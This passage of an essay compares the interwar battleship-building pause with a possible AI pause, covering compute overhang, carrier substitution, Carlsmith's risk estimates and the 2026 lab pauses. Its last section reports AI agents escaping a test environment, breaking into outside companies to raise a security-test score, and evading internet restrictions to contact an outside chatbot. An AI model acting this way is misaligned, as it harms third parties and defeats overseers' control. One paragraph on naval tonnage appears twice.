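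Those dates already look late. They are based on a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, but METR, which measures the trend, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The model also rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own software without more chips. Carlsmith also expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, but notes that AI systems doing research could speed it up.

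### Aircraft carriers as an example

In an online discussion that began around December 2023, people debated whether the building holiday was an example of overhang. The original poster had looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress to find a technology that had stalled for outside reasons and then caught up because its inputs had improved.

The closest match to overhang was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars, and the record rose very quickly for two years, though it did not quite return to its old trend. The author concluded that overhang was uncommon and that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace.

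One commenter offered the Washington treaty as a counterexample, saying that the United States added 141 aircraft carriers but only ten battleships during the Second World War.

The post then examined figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other major navy. After talking to the writer of Naval Gazing, the author decided the figures were unreliable. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The author could not find data for the period accurate even to within a factor of two. Good data might not have settled the matter, because the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The author still thought overhang was uncommon.

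The commenter answered that only the number of carriers mattered, and counted each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a fleet carrier. By this count, the American fleet grew from 7.3 carriers to 61.2, an 8.4-fold rise. The commenter argued that aircraft had kept improving while navies built few ships, and that the United States then used years of progress all at once.

The count has a small flaw. Twenty-seven new fleet carriers and 114 escort carriers come to exactly 61.2, so the later figure seems to leave out existing carriers and any losses. The increase would still be very large after correction.

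Another participant replied that the carrier fleet grew because of the war, and that without the treaties or the war, the United States would not have had more than thirty fleet carriers in 1945. This participant also disputed the commenter's claim that carriers could defeat every other kind of ship, saying that carrier planes sank only two battleships at sea and that each sinking took many aircraft.

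The post then looked at figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other major navy. Its author decided that the figures were unreliable after talking to the writer of Naval Gazing. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The author found no data for the period that were accurate even to within a factor of two. Even good data might not have settled the matter, because the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The author still thought overhang was uncommon.

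The reply about the war is convincing, and the treaty's terms give another reason to doubt the carrier example. The treaty limited carriers but let navies keep building them, so carriers are not evidence of what happens when a halted technology restarts. The great increase in carriers also came after the United States entered the war in December 1941, almost five years after the battleship halt ended.

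The carrier is a better example of substitution. Aircraft improved until carriers, which were permitted, became more valuable than the restricted battleships. A ban on only the largest training runs might have a similar effect if researchers found other ways to make AI more capable. The commenter expected companies to combine many smaller models into larger systems. This would be a problem for a pause, but it could begin during the pause and would not depend on a sudden restart.

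### Arguments for and against a pause

Overhang is a serious objection because the final steps towards very powerful AI may be the most dangerous. If companies took those steps in months instead of years, safety researchers would have less time to study each new model and governments less time to respond. Carlsmith accepts this as a possible drawback and worries that the sudden release of built-up progress could harm a society that had not adapted to it.

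A longer pause would also be harder to enforce. If leading companies stopped and algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of their compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI while compute grows, also finds a limit to how long a pause can last before a follower overtakes the leader. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but research on algorithms can be done in an ordinary office and is much easier to hide. Battleships were easier to monitor because they had to be built in large shipyards, although Japan did conceal the size of the *Yamato*'s guns.

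Supporters of a pause can answer that overhang cancels only part of the delay. In the table above, the companies that pause never overtake those that do not. Opponents therefore have to show that the faster catch-up would do more harm than the delay would do good, not just that progress would speed up after the pause.

A pause also does not have to end in an unrestricted race. Carlsmith prefers rules that stay in force as AI advances, with regulators allowing each new step once developers can show that it is safe. Unused chips would then be less dangerous, because companies could not use them all at once to train the most powerful model possible.

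The Washington treaty had a similar safeguard, although none of these writers makes the comparison. It spread Britain's ten replacement battleships over six years and limited the size of each. But the London treaty cancelled that schedule, and when Britain resumed building, it started five battleships in seven months. A plan for a gradual restart helps only if governments still follow it when the pause ends.

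Carlsmith also estimates that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that something other than AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. If safe superintelligence ended both dangers, a delay would prolong them. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk from AI by enough each year to justify a delay of several years, though perhaps not of decades. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now and generally favours a delay of a few years at most.

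Whether one country should stop also depends on its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, describes a situation in which everyone might be safer moving slowly but slowing down alone is too risky. Carlsmith thinks the incentives may favour restraint more than this suggests. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your country then has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but a strong reason to hold back if its rival does, because racing would add 40 percentage points of risk.

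Carlsmith chose these numbers for illustration, and the argument works only if both governments believe in the danger. The naval powers had a more obvious reason to cooperate in 1921, because none could comfortably afford the naval race.

Carlsmith concludes that restraint for at least a few years is possible and worth pursuing. He worries less about overhang than about an international system strong enough to enforce a pause, which could concentrate power dangerously, or about democracies losing their lead to authoritarian states.

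### What each industry needs to restart

A pause in AI would stop different kinds of work than the battleship holiday did. None of the sources on AI discussed here compares the two industries in detail, so the comparison in this table is an inference.

| Needed for a restart | Battleships | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Turret pits and armour-hardening shops, with almost no other customers | AI chips and data centres, which can also run existing models |
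| General equipment | Slipways and turbine works, which also served liners and cruisers | Power supplies and many chip factories, which also serve other industries |
| Written knowledge | Drawings, patents and incomplete trial records | Code, research papers and records of training runs |
| Skilled people | Draughtsmen, fitters and furnacemen | Researchers and engineers |
| Stored products | Old ships and turrets, which wear out | Model weights, which companies can copy exactly |

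AI equipment has more customers than the equipment for building battleships did. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top AI laboratories, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies could keep using their chips to run existing models during a pause.

However, the owners of those chips might buy fewer new ones. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than that of the industry as a whole. A long ban on training would reduce demand from some of the fastest-growing customers, and investors might expect worse to come. Within weeks of losing the battlecruiser orders, Cammell's directors abandoned their plan to modernise the company's armour shops. If chip buyers reacted similarly, less computing power would build up than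 the simple calculation suggests.

Governments could prevent a compute overhang by stopping chip production, but this would make erosion of the chip industry more likely. Carlsmith notes that advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including ASML and TSMC, that use extremely expensive, specialised equipment. These companies would have more work than a turret maker did in 1930, because phones and ordinary computers would still need chips. But suppliers that served only the most advanced AI chips could lose staff or leave the business. Keeping chip factories busy would reduce this danger but leave more compute available when AI development resumed.

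An AI model's weights have no close equivalent in shipbuilding. The nearest is the *Vanguard*'s old turrets, but those needed reconditioning. A company could store a model for ten years and run it again with the same abilities, provided it kept suitable hardware and software. Erasing the weights would destroy far more of what the company had achieved than stopping the next training run.

A model's weights preserve its abilities, but not everything its makers learned. Engineers may know why an earlier training run failed, or how to keep thousands of chips working together, without having written it all down. AI developers have probably kept more of this knowledge in code and records than Sheffield's shell makers kept of theirs, but the people who know the rest could still disperse during a long pause.

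The models themselves might replace some of that lost labour. Axios reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code by June 2026. If a pause allowed companies to keep using such models, they could restart with skilled programming help already available, whereas Vickers-Armstrongs had no way to store the skills of its turret draughtsmen. The 80 per cent figure comes from Anthropic, however, and writing most of the code is not the same as knowing how to plan and run a large training project.

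### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score in a security test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

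According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Anthropic reported a partial halt of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
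| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, with no fixed end date |

Anthropic also halted security tests by outside groups. But neither company stopped all its work in the summer. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to AFP.

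OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

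Many people in the industry want slowdowns to go further. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international system that could slow development. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

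The summer's pauses were too brief to test either overhang or erosion. If the world's AI compute triples in a year, it grows by only about 4 per cent in two weeks. A jump that small would be almost impossible to distinguish from the normal differences between successive models. The companies also expected to resume soon, so they had little reason to dismiss researchers or sell equipment. Anyone who did leave could find similar work at a competitor, as John Brown's ironworkers did when another yard on the Clyde had a liner to build.

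The damage to battleship building took much longer to appear. John Brown's shipyard broke up its main ironwork squad three years after losing its battlecruiser order, and Vickers and Armstrong merged their arms businesses about three years after that. The shortage of turret draughtsmen became obvious only in 1936.
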